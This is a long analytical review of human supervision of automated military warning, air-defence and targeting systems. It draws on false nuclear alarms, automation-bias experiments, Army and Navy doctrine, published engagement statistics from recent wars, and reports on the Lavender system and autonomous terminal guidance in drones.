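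This alarm went further up the chain of command than any of the documented American ones, reaching the head of state. Opening the briefcase allowed Yeltsin to consult and to give an order, but it is not evidence that he was about to give one. Claims that the world was minutes from war go beyond what is known.

### What a second sensor can catch

In November 1979 and June 1980, officers could reach a sound judgement quickly because they could compare a suspect display with data from satellites and radars that did not share its fault. The crew of *Gettysburg*, however, had lost both the equipment and the data link that might have corrected their false picture.

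Checking a warning against a second kind of sensor helps less when the rocket is real. A satellite could have confirmed the Norwegian launch, and radar did track it, but the Russians still had to work out where it was going. The Soviet training launch of March 1980 posed the same problem. In such cases people need a few more minutes of tracking, or advance notice that reaches the crew on duty.

Officers also asked whether the reported attack made sense. Petrov doubted that anyone would attack with only five missiles. In June 1978, a false warning came from a radar that was among the last in the detection sequence. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) noted that this made an attack very unlikely from the start, presumably because other sensors should have detected a real attack earlier.

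This kind of judgement did not help much in November 1979, when the test data showed a full-scale attack of the kind NORAD expected. It can also be wrong, because a few submarine-launched missiles could destroy command posts and radars before a larger attack. An officer who dismissed every small warning might therefore miss the start of a real war.

### Sagan's argument about redundancy

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that adding safeguards can cause accidents. Each backup adds parts and connections, which can fail in combinations the designers did not foresee. A backup can also hide a fault or lead people to assume that someone else will catch it.

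The June alarms support his argument. The messages containing the false numbers were themselves a safeguard, since NORAD sent them only to check that the lines worked. The second alarm came while engineers were trying to diagnose the first. An aircraft also took off as a result of the conference called to end the confusion.

Hart and Goldwater reply that the whole system worked, because people recognised the machine's error and prevented any irrevocable step. SAC's crews had started their engines, which protected the bombers without launching them. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy, a defender of land-based missiles, uses the senators' findings to reject the claim that false warnings nearly led to war. In 1985 testimony, however, GAO recalled that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and reported that false events had not stopped.

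The senators are right that no one with authority to launch nuclear weapons considered doing so during these alarms. But Sagan also asked what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, and the calm response in June 1980 does not show that. The Soviet Union might also have reacted to American precautions. Brezhnev complained in *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter* of "extreme anxiety" after the 1979 alarm.

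Redundancy also exposed the error, because SAC could see the sensors' own data as well as NORAD's summary. Sagan's argument is therefore strongest against backups that share equipment or add complicated connections, and weaker against a separate sensor that people can read directly.

By the late 1970s, American war plans included an option to launch while enemy missiles were still in flight, based on sensor reports alone. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, thought this weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

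### Why these cases give no failure rate

None of the four threat assessment conferences ended in a launch. If each had carried the same independent risk of one, the 95% upper confidence limit on that risk would be 53% per conference. Counting all 147 conferences about possible threats lowers the limit to 2%. Neither figure is a usable estimate, because officers dismissed most of those warnings long before anyone could have considered a launch.

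The alarms were not independent, because the June alarms shared one faulty circuit and officers who had been through the first were better prepared for the second. All of the American cases happened in peacetime, when officers have good reason to doubt a warning. Since no missile attack conference ever met on a real warning, the record does not show how a president would decide.

### Promises of human control

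In the 1980s, the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter for retaliating if an attack killed its leaders. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to Soviet missiles.

Nuclear states have since publicly promised to keep people in control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with it that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American defence act passed the following month made it national policy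 that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision.

The American, British and French commitments extend to the information that reaches a leader, while the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision. A state could automate its whole warning system, give its leader a single conclusion and three minutes to respond, and still comply with the wording of that statement. In June 1980, besides the right to say no, the officers had a second set of screens connected directly to the sensors and enough time to look at them.

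## Experiments on people supervising automated systems under time pressure

Experimenters can control how often the machine errs, give everyone the same cases, and count correct decisions as well as mistakes. They can also rerun a scenario with a better display or a more accurate machine, which accident investigators cannot do.

Researchers distinguish three effects. People who supervise a reliable machine may stop watching it and miss its failures, which is a lapse of attention. They may act on wrong advice that they could have checked, which is the plainest form of automation bias. They may also reject good advice, often because earlier alarms were false. Some psychologists also count lapses of attention as automation bias and call them errors of omission.

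### Watching a machine that usually works

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published a well-known experiment on lapses of attention in 1993. Participants in a simplified flight simulator steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The automation occasionally failed, and participants had to notice. They caught about 33% of the failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and 82% when it kept switching between high and low. In a second experiment, participants who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures.

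The participants could therefore see the failures, but because they had other work to do, they gave little attention to a machine whose behaviour never seemed to change. This was a fairly sensible way to divide their time, so telling people to be more vigilant is unlikely to achieve much. Missile crews also have competing tasks, such as answering radios and following other tracks.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, some with an automated aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to but failed to announce a few. Students with the aid responded to 59% of those few events, compared with 97% for students without it.

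The evidence on how tiredness affects people's use of automated cues is mixed. In an undersea threat-detection task, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) found that automatic cues did not help participants detect more threats when they were alert. Detection with the cues did not decline as participants tired. But tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, so their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

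Performance also depends on how many objects people supervise. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) reports an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain (2004) on supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Groups of 13 or 14 people controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with new targets arriving every two or four minutes. Performance and awareness of the situation fell markedly at 16 missiles, at both rates. Air traffic control studies found a decline at about the same number.

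A Tomahawk flies for a long time, and its operator gets minutes between decisions. The operator in the earlier missile example had time to check only four tracks, so sixteen is not a safe limit for air defence.

### Acting on wrong advice

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman tested imperfect advice in a simulated command post in 2007. Eighteen participants matched friendly weapons to enemy targets, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. One version of the aid only organised the information, while three others recommended a decision. Both kinds of aid made people faster when they were correct. When the 80% aid was wrong, the recommendations reduced accuracy more than the organised information did. With the 60% aid, both kinds worsened performance.

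This study is small, but its result is useful for designers. A person who gets sorted data still has to compare the options and may notice a mistake while doing so, but a person who gets a finished recommendation can skip the comparison and probably will when under time pressure.

Newer experiments have used a different procedure, in which participants give a first answer about what they see, receive advice, and may then change their answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked members of the public to sort aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated this with cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with civilians of similar age and education from the first study. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to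 Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes with a talking robot as adviser. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked participants whether two photographs showed the same person.

| Study | Participants | Time to look | Share of advice that was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | 7 or 10 s | About half | People changed their answer after AI advice 16% to 25% of the time, depending on their background in AI |
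| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | 7 or 10 s | About half | Given wrong AI advice, cadets followed it 8% of the time and civilians 18% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 135 adults | About 5 s of images, then no limit | About half | People reversed 58% of their identifications when the robot disagreed |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 adults in the United States | 2, 5 or 10 s | 7.7% | The aid helped most at 2 s, but people using it were less accurate than the aid alone |

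In the nine-country study, people who knew nothing about AI changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those who knew a little and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a technology but not enough to see its limits.

Their measure is only loosely related to error, though, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The participants could also barely tell the aircraft apart, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. In practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when random guessing would give 2.5.

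The cadets averaged 77% in the same practice rounds, against 52% for the comparison group. They were still less likely to follow wrong advice after statistical adjustment for practice score, background in AI, age and sex. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Timing may also have contributed, because the civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and a great many people first used AI in between.

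The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested. The matched civilians changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. The two advisers had the same error rate, so the descriptions were no guide to their accuracy. An army would want its officers to pay attention to test results, but relying on them is safe only if the testing was sound.

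In Holbrook's experiment, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as enemy or civilian, and then had to remember how one of them had been marked. They were right 72% of the time before a robot commented. When the robot disagreed, which it did at random, their accuracy fell to 54% and they reversed their decision about whether to fire a missile 62% of the time. The task included a reminder that mistakes could kill children. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference.

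Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but the participants had no way of knowing how accurate the robot was. When two observers who make mistakes independently disagree about which of two answers is right, the more accurate observer is more likely to be correct. Anyone who assumed that the robot was right more than 72% of the time was therefore correct, on that assumption, to give way. The participants did use some judgement, since they kept their answers more often when they felt sure of them and when the answers were correct. The experiment shows how easily an untested machine can sway people who are unsure, but it doesn't show that they would keep obeying one they had seen fail.

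The researchers told Hua's participants that the aid was right 92.3% of the time, but their results still got worse whenever it was wrong, at all three viewing times. The photographs had disappeared by the time the advice arrived, so participants could not look again. A crew with a false track on its screen can query another sensor if there is time. An earlier version of the experiment, using easier faces, found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant, so the effect of time pressure may depend on how hard the task is.

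### Refusing good advice

People also learn to ignore a machine that has often been wrong. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested students in 1995 with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were genuine.

This habit, called probability matching, would be disastrous in air defence. In the earlier example with one hostile track in 500, only 17% of the classifier's alarms were correct. If a crew could not tell true alarms from false ones and acted on 17% of them, it would ignore about five attacks in six. It would do better to decide how much harm each kind of error causes and apply the same threshold to every alarm.

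In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley compared a monitor that gave too many false alarms with one that missed too many real faults. The missed faults led people to check the raw data more often. False alarms did more harm overall, because people responded less readily when the alarm sounded and also trusted the machine less when it was silent. Lowering an alarm's threshold to catch every fault may therefore cause operators to overlook more of them.

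People may also distrust a machine on principle. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, some participants said that a computer could not understand morality, and none mentioned following the robot's advice blindly. These are self-reports, however, and Holbrook's participants might well have said the same, even though most of them deferred to the machine.

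In the West Point experiment, people seem to have rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and followed wrong advice in 3.9%. For civilians, the figures were 45.1% and 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, and the AI was right in only about half of them, so taken literally, they mean that the cadets rejected nearly 90% of the correct advice they received.

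The likely explanation is how the researchers counted trials. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals of 516 and 1,592 are almost exactly what one would expect from all the easier trials with AI advice. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer was counted as rejecting good advice, and the finding on refusal would not hold. The finding on wrong advice would still hold, because only people who changed their answers were counted as following it.

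### Remedies, and the seconds they take

The largest research effort on naval crews began in 1990, after USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655. The U.S. Office of Naval Research set up a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which studied officers and teams in simulated ship control rooms and developed new training and displays for them.

One TADMUS prototype showed the recent history of a track and the evidence for and against each explanation of it. In simulator trials, experienced officers who used it were more likely to take defensive action in time, and they spent less effort asking colleagues to clarify the situation. It is one of the few remedies that saved time, because it replaced spoken questions with a display that everyone could read.

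The programme also trained teams to pass on information before anyone asked for it, with short, regular summaries from the leader. Teams with this training performed better under heavy workload than teams without it. The crews were small and the attacks were simulated, but the participants were naval personnel doing something close to their real jobs, which is rare in later experiments.

Another remedy is to let people see the machine fail during training. Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Students who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses in training later checked more of the data before accepting its advice, though still not all of it. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense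 Systems*, recommend the same for Patriot crews and quote the Defense Science Board's call for scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". They had no trial to report and based their recommendation on the accidents and on general research about expertise. The extra checks this training encourages take time in combat.

Designers can also show how confident the machine is in its advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 study of people managing uncrewed vehicles, tested this separately from showing the reasons for the advice. Seeing the reasons made people more accurate in deciding when to use the advice, but a confidence rating improved neither their accuracy nor their speed. Some earlier studies found a benefit from alarms graded by likelihood, but their participants were also doing another task. Confidence displays may therefore help busy crews more than idle ones,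 although this is not settled.

Forcing people to pause reduces bias but uses up time they are short of. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had people judge the nutritional content of meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to wait for the advice, some had to ask for it, and others had to answer first. People followed wrong advice less often under these rules than when they were shown the advice with an explanation straight away, but they liked the rules least. The participants were not under time pressure. A crew facing the 900 m/s missile in the earlier calculation has 8 seconds after the track forms, so even a short pause could lose them their only shot.

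Deciding before seeing the advice has the same problem. If a first identification takes 7 seconds, as in the harder rounds of the aircraft experiments, one second remains to read the machine's answer and reconsider. The participants in Hua's and Holbrook's studies and the cadets all answered before seeing the advice, and some still followed it when it was wrong. None of these studies had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much answering first helped.

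### When two are better than one

Hua's participants did better with the aid than without it, but they overruled it when it was right and scored below the 92.3% it achieved alone. This result runs counter to the assumption, often made by supporters of human supervision, that a person and a machine together will outperform either alone.

Simple arithmetic shows how hard it is for them to do better. People typically get 20% to 30% of unfamiliar face comparisons wrong. Suppose that a person is right 75% of the time, the aid is right 92.3% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the aid is right is:

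(0.923 × 0.25) ÷ (0.923 × 0.25 + 0.077 × 0.75) ≈ 80%

A person who overruled the aid in every disagreement would be wrong four times out of five, and one who never overruled it would only match its accuracy. To do better than the aid, the person has to recognise the one in five disagreements where it is wrong, which requires either a well-founded sense of certainty or a fact that the aid doesn't have.

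In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

Jonathon Phillips and colleagues reported in 2018 that averaging the ratings of a trained forensic face examiner and a good algorithm gave more accurate results than either alone. But the examiners had months to complete the test, the two ratings were made independently, and a formula combined them. A missile operator reading a recommendation has little time, has already seen the system's answer, and must combine it with their own judgement. The closest equivalent in air defence would be two independent assessments of a track, with a rule agreed beforehand for cases where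 they differ.

### From the laboratory to a missile crew

Most of the participants were students or members of the public, and soldiers might do better. The cadets' results are some evidence for this, but the cadets were officers in training who spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey for a little course credit. Experienced people can also be misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

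The effect of the invented stakes is harder to judge, because nobody in these studies could die or kill anyone, and fear might make people either more careful or quicker to accept an answer. Holbrook's participants did at least seem reluctant to simulate killing, since they changed their minds less often after identifying a target as civilian.

The biggest difference between these experiments and real use is probably how often the machine errs. Researchers need enough errors to count, so their machines are wrong in one case in 13 to one case in two. A weapon in service may go months without a visible mistake. Parasuraman's experiment suggests that people watch a machine less closely when its reliability is constant, so the experiments probably understate lapses of attention. They may also understate deference, because a crew that has seen a thousand correct classifications has far better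 grounds for trust than someone who met a robot ten minutes earlier. They could understate or overstate refusal after false alarms, depending on how many false tracks the crew has seen.

The time limits in the experiments also differ from those in combat. The aircraft and face studies limited how long people could look at the evidence, and Holbrook's participants could then deliberate for as long as they liked. An air defence crew may be able to see the track throughout but must act before a deadline. According to Cummings and her co-authors, operators of a Patriot system in automatic mode have about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. That is longer than the limits in most of these experiments, but in that time the operators must do everything from noticing the track to contacting anyone who might know what it is.

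### Two services with similar automation

Laboratory studies mostly test individuals, who have no doctrine to follow and no superior to answer to. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines organisations by comparing how the U.S. Army has run Patriot with how the Navy has run Aegis, which has similar automatic functions.

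The Army and the Navy used these functions very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and training centred on drills. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each air track. They could do this by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode, and their training material warned that the equipment could fail. CSET concludes that the Army built in a bias towards the machine and the Navy a bias towards people, and that both approaches have led to fatal mistakes.

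The comparison shows that the equipment alone does not determine how much people rely on it. It cannot show which approach is safer, because the services defend different things in different airspace and there were too few accidents to compare. The Navy's own inquiry credited Aegis only with reporting Iran Air 655's altitude and speed correctly, so the crew had no correct identification to reject. This contradicts CSET's statement that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this.

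Distrust of the machine can also make a crew more likely to fire. The 1991 Navy training manual that CSET quotes warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells crews to seek more information about a contact that does not reply. If time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so a sailor who followed it would fire despite doubting the equipment.

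## How authorisation works in systems in regular use

Armed forces rarely publish details of engagements that went as planned. Most of what is known about ordinary operation comes from manufacturers' specifications, interviews with crews, and totals that governments announce during wars. These sources are less reliable than an accident inquiry, but they cover thousands of engagements.

### What the catalogue of 28 systems measures

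Bode and Watts compiled their catalogue of air defence systems to find out how far automation has reduced the operator's part in firing. It covers 11 close-in systems such as Phalanx, 11 longer-range ones such as Patriot and Iron Dome, and 6 designed to stop ballistic missiles. They described each system's automated functions and upgrades but did not score human control. Where they could find the data, they also recorded two rough indicators, which are the time the system takes in automatic mode between detecting a target and firing at it, and the number of targets it can handle at once.

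Five of the close-in systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir, reportedly react in about six seconds. Russia's longer-range S-400 takes 9 or 10 seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. People who helped design India's ballistic missile defence have said it is so automated that a person may be needed only to call off an interception. Bode and Watts conclude that, through successive upgrades, operators have gone from actively controlling these systems to passively supervising them, doing little more than confirming or vetoing the machine's choices.

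The reaction time is a poor guide to human control because it measures how fast the machine works when nobody intervenes. The ship in the earlier example had to launch within 70 seconds, so a machine that needs six seconds would leave its operator 64 seconds, and a slower machine would leave less. The number of targets matters more, since one person taking 10 seconds over each would need six minutes to approve 36 engagements.

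Specifications also give little information about how forces use these systems in practice. Bode and Watts acknowledge that rules of engagement are mostly secret, that manufacturers may exaggerate, and that a force may own a system with an automatic mode and not use that mode. Manufacturers may also call a system "autonomous" in sales material only because it can work without a wider network.

British statements about Phalanx show that an official description may leave unclear how a weapon is authorised. In 2014 Lord Astor told Parliament, on behalf of the Ministry of Defence, that a person authorised every release of a weapon, including Phalanx. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a parliamentary committee that Phalanx can detect, track and engage missiles without immediate human supervision once a crew activates it in automatic mode. Both statements are true if "authorise" includes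 switching the gun on, which is advance authorisation. The minister did not make clear which kind of authorisation he meant.

The human role has not always shrunk. The U.S. Army, for example, allows only manual engagement of aircraft. An upgrade to Crotale, a French close-in system, gave operators an infrared camera, which the manufacturer says lets them tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. Bode and Watts's conclusion fits defence against ballistic missiles and last-ditch defence of ships much better than defence against aircraft and drones.

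### How crews decided in the Red Sea

In October 2023 the Houthis began firing drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea. *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) reports that by January 2025 American ships, aircraft and submarines had engaged more than 400 of these drones and missiles. The ships had fired 220 missiles and 160 rounds from their five-inch guns. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reports 380 separate engagements, but this is almost certainly a count of shots, because it equals the sum of the missiles and gun rounds.

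Counts for individual ships also differ. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) reports 51 engagements for the destroyer USS *Carney*, while Janes gives 55 engagements and 71 missiles over 235 days. On either count, *Carney* had an engagement every four or five days on average, with long periods of watching in between. This is much closer to the conditions in which people stop noticing a machine's failures than to a laboratory test with an error every few minutes.

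A warship's crew fights from its combat information centre, a dark room where 10 to 20 sailors work under a tactical action officer. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) describes the work, based on accounts from serving and retired officers. When an unknown track appears, a sailor selects it on the console, compares its height, speed and direction with those expected of friendly aircraft, and challenges it again if the answer is unclear. A former destroyer captain said he would first assume that a track heading for the carrier at 10,000 feet and 340 knots was an American F/A-18, and would expect other systems to confirm it. But when a drone and a returning jet are at the same bearing and distance, the radar or the sailors can swap their labels.

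Sand and heat can also produce radar streaks that look like something approaching at 780 knots and then vanish. The former captain feared that crews were so used to dismissing these streaks that they could one day dismiss a missile. A ship doesn't fully control how its own tracks are identified, because another unit can force an identification onto a track over the data link even if the two disagree.

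Sailors doing this work supervise actively, and they have more time with drones than with missiles. If an attack drone flew at 50 m/s towards the ship in the earlier calculation, at the same height as the missile, the crew would have more than seven minutes between the drone crossing the horizon and the last useful launch. Small drones may be detected long after they cross the horizon, but the main difficulty is identifying them. A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile coming out of Yemen was easy to recognise, whereas drones behaved like aeroplanes.

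Anti-ship ballistic missiles leave far less time. Commander Jeremy Robertson, *Carney*'s captain, told reporters that the whole process took 9 to 20 seconds. In that time the crew had to determine whether the missile was heading for them and within reach, and make sure nobody was on deck. He did not mention working out whose missile it was, which fits the general presumption that ballistic missiles are hostile. He also said he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers, which suggests that he had delegated the decision to them.

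The closest call on record was on 30 January 2024, when the destroyer USS *Gravely* used Phalanx to destroy a cruise missile about a mile away. At 300 m/s, the missile was about five seconds from impact. Sailors may have watched it for some seconds before that, so one of them could conceivably have approved the burst. The gun was more likely in automatic mode, but Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* describes it only as automated, without specifying its mode. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that nobody had explained why the ship's longer-range weapons did not stop the missile.

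None of these accounts confirms that automatic mode was used. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that engineers and operators adjusted the radars and other Aegis equipment during the campaign to cope with local conditions and mixed attacks. The system could therefore behave differently from the one a crew had trained on.

### Israel and the wars with Iran

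During the war of June 2025, Iran fired around 550 ballistic missiles at Israel. *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports that American forces used more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s against them, in addition to Israel's own interceptors. Little has been published about how Israel authorises interceptions. Arrow, Israel's defence against ballistic missiles, can run in automatic mode in certain circumstances. Iron Dome's operators can override the system's plan, but no published figures show how often operators do so.

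Iran then attacked Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is quoted in TWZ's *Largest Patriot salvo in U.S. military history* as saying that soldiers outside turned a key that gave a lieutenant in the control vehicle command of the missiles. He said the crew expected to have about 120 seconds to succeed or fail. Bertuccelli's estimate of 50 to 100 seconds for the Patriot sequence would just fit within that time if the interceptors reached their targets quickly. The crews had known for hours that an attack was likely, which made a false alarm less probable than in the crowded skies of 2003.

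The war that began in 2026 was much larger. By 6 April, air defences in the United Arab Emirates had engaged 519 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,210 drones, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defences successfully intercept 12 ballistic missiles, 2 cruise missiles* (2026). Four-fifths of these targets were drones, which give people more time to decide.

Earlier figures in Hit 96.7's *UAE intercepts 8 ballistic missiles, 26 drones on Tuesday* include the targets that were not intercepted. The defences destroyed 241 of 262 ballistic missiles (92%) and intercepted 1,385 of 1,475 drones (94%). Nineteen of the other 21 missiles fell into the sea, and operators may have chosen not to intercept some of those. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the United States had not independently verified the rates reported by the Emirates and Kuwait, but that these rates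 are consistent with Ukraine's when Ukraine has enough air defence systems.

JINSA (2026), a pro-Israel American research group, found drones far harder to detect and defeat than missiles, and counted more than twice as many hits from them. Drones' slower speed gives operators more time to decide only if someone detects them early enough.

TWZ's *Army downed more than 1400 Iranian missiles and drones in Epic Fury* reports that the U.S. Army made about 16% of all interceptions by the United States, Israel and Arab states. If the 16% refers to all 1,400, the total was about 8,750. The 1,400 also includes interceptions from the 2025 war, so the 2026 total may be nearer 8,000. Central Command would not release the numbers for the U.S. Navy and Air Force.

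### How many engagements lie behind each known error

The table compares the number of friendly aircraft that defenders are known to have fired on with the approximate number of engagements. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if each engagement were independent.

| Campaign | Engagements | Friendly aircraft fired on | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Iraq, 2003 | 11 | 2 | 18% | 2% to 52% |
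| U.S. Navy, Red Sea, October 2023 to January 2025 | About 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.06% to 1.8% |
| All defenders against Iran, 2026 | About 8,000 | 3 | 0.04% | 0.008% to 0.11% |

In the Red Sea, *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s and hit one. In 2026, three F-15Es were lost over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could include the fighter suspected in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that in September the Congressional Research Service still listed all three as friendly-fire losses.

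If a fighter pilot was responsible, ground and ship defences have no publicly known error of this kind in that war. If they had made all 8,000 interceptions, the 95% upper limit on their error rate would be about one in 2,700. They made fewer, so the limit is higher. The true uncertainty is larger than any of these ranges, because the aircraft in each recent case were lost or attacked in a single episode. Counted by episode, there was one known error in about 400 engagements in the Red Sea and one in about 8,000 in 2026.

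The percentages fell mostly because there were more hostile targets, so they are weak evidence that crews or machines have improved greatly since 2003. If Patriot crews had made the same two mistakes in 2003 while firing at 400 enemy missiles instead of nine, their rate would also have been 0.5%. Counts of the friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone would allow a fairer comparison, but nobody has published them for the Red Sea or the 2026 war. The published totals also combine automatic and semi-automatic engagements, so they cannot show which mode is safer.

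### Errors that stay out of the count

A shootdown of a crewed aircraft is hard to hide, but many other mistakes leave little trace. A ship that fires at clutter or a false track loses a missile and may record the target as destroyed. A crew that fires at a friendly aircraft and misses may not have to explain the mistake publicly. In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at an American drone in the Red Sea, and neither hit. The German defence ministry confirmed the mistake after press reports, but the American totals do not include it.

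False engagements are easier to notice over towns than over open sea or in the middle of a real raid, where they might pass for a successful defence. In March 2018, Iron Dome launched about twenty interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza, which it had classified as rockets. Residents saw the interceptors, and the Israeli army had to explain them.

Governments also have reasons to release favourable figures first, and interception counts leave out engagements that failed. A mistaken decision to hold fire on a real attacker becomes public mainly when something is hit.

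The U.S. Navy probably has the data for a better estimate. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded its surface forces, said that ships sent back terabytes of data from each Red Sea engagement and that analysts processed it within 48 hours, down from about 40 days at the start of the campaign. These records could show what a track looked like before the crew fired, how long the crew took, and perhaps which mode they used. If the Navy published even the totals, outside researchers could answer several questions they now have to guess at.

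### Twenty seconds for a name on a list

Officers sometimes also approve strikes quickly when no missile is approaching. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that early in the war officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike.

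According to these officers, the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. That would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who shared a fighter's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one. The officers also said the army knew from a sample check that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not necessarily attack them.

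The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. This denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find unknown militants from their resemblance to known ones. The army does not dispute that the database exists and was used in intelligence work, but the 20-second figure, the size of the list and the error rate rest on anonymous testimony. Several officers gave similar accounts, which makes the practice credible, but without records nobody outside the army can say how common it was.

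Even if the testimony is accurate, it does not show that people lacked the time to check the machine's output. Fifty analysts working eight hours a day could have spent ten minutes on each of 37,000 people in about 15 days. A target's location can change within minutes, but his membership of an armed group usually does not, so analysts could have checked it in advance. Air defence crews are short of time because the missile is already on its way, whereas in Gaza, by the officers' account, commanders created the shortage by wanting more targets sooner.

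### Drones that finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, operators of small attack drones often lose the radio link in the last part of the flight, because of jamming or because the drone drops behind trees and buildings. Manufacturers have responded with computer-vision modules. The operator selects a target on the video feed and locks on to it. The software then follows that object in the image and steers the drone into it, even if the link is lost. Ukrainian units and their suppliers have described this practice openly.

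*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukrainian loitering munitions release force without human approval in the final stage. If the operator has locked the target, a person has already approved the attack on that object and does not approve it again at the end. For a drone flying at 25 m/s, that decision comes 40 seconds before impact if the operator locks on from a kilometre away, or 20 seconds before if from 500 m.

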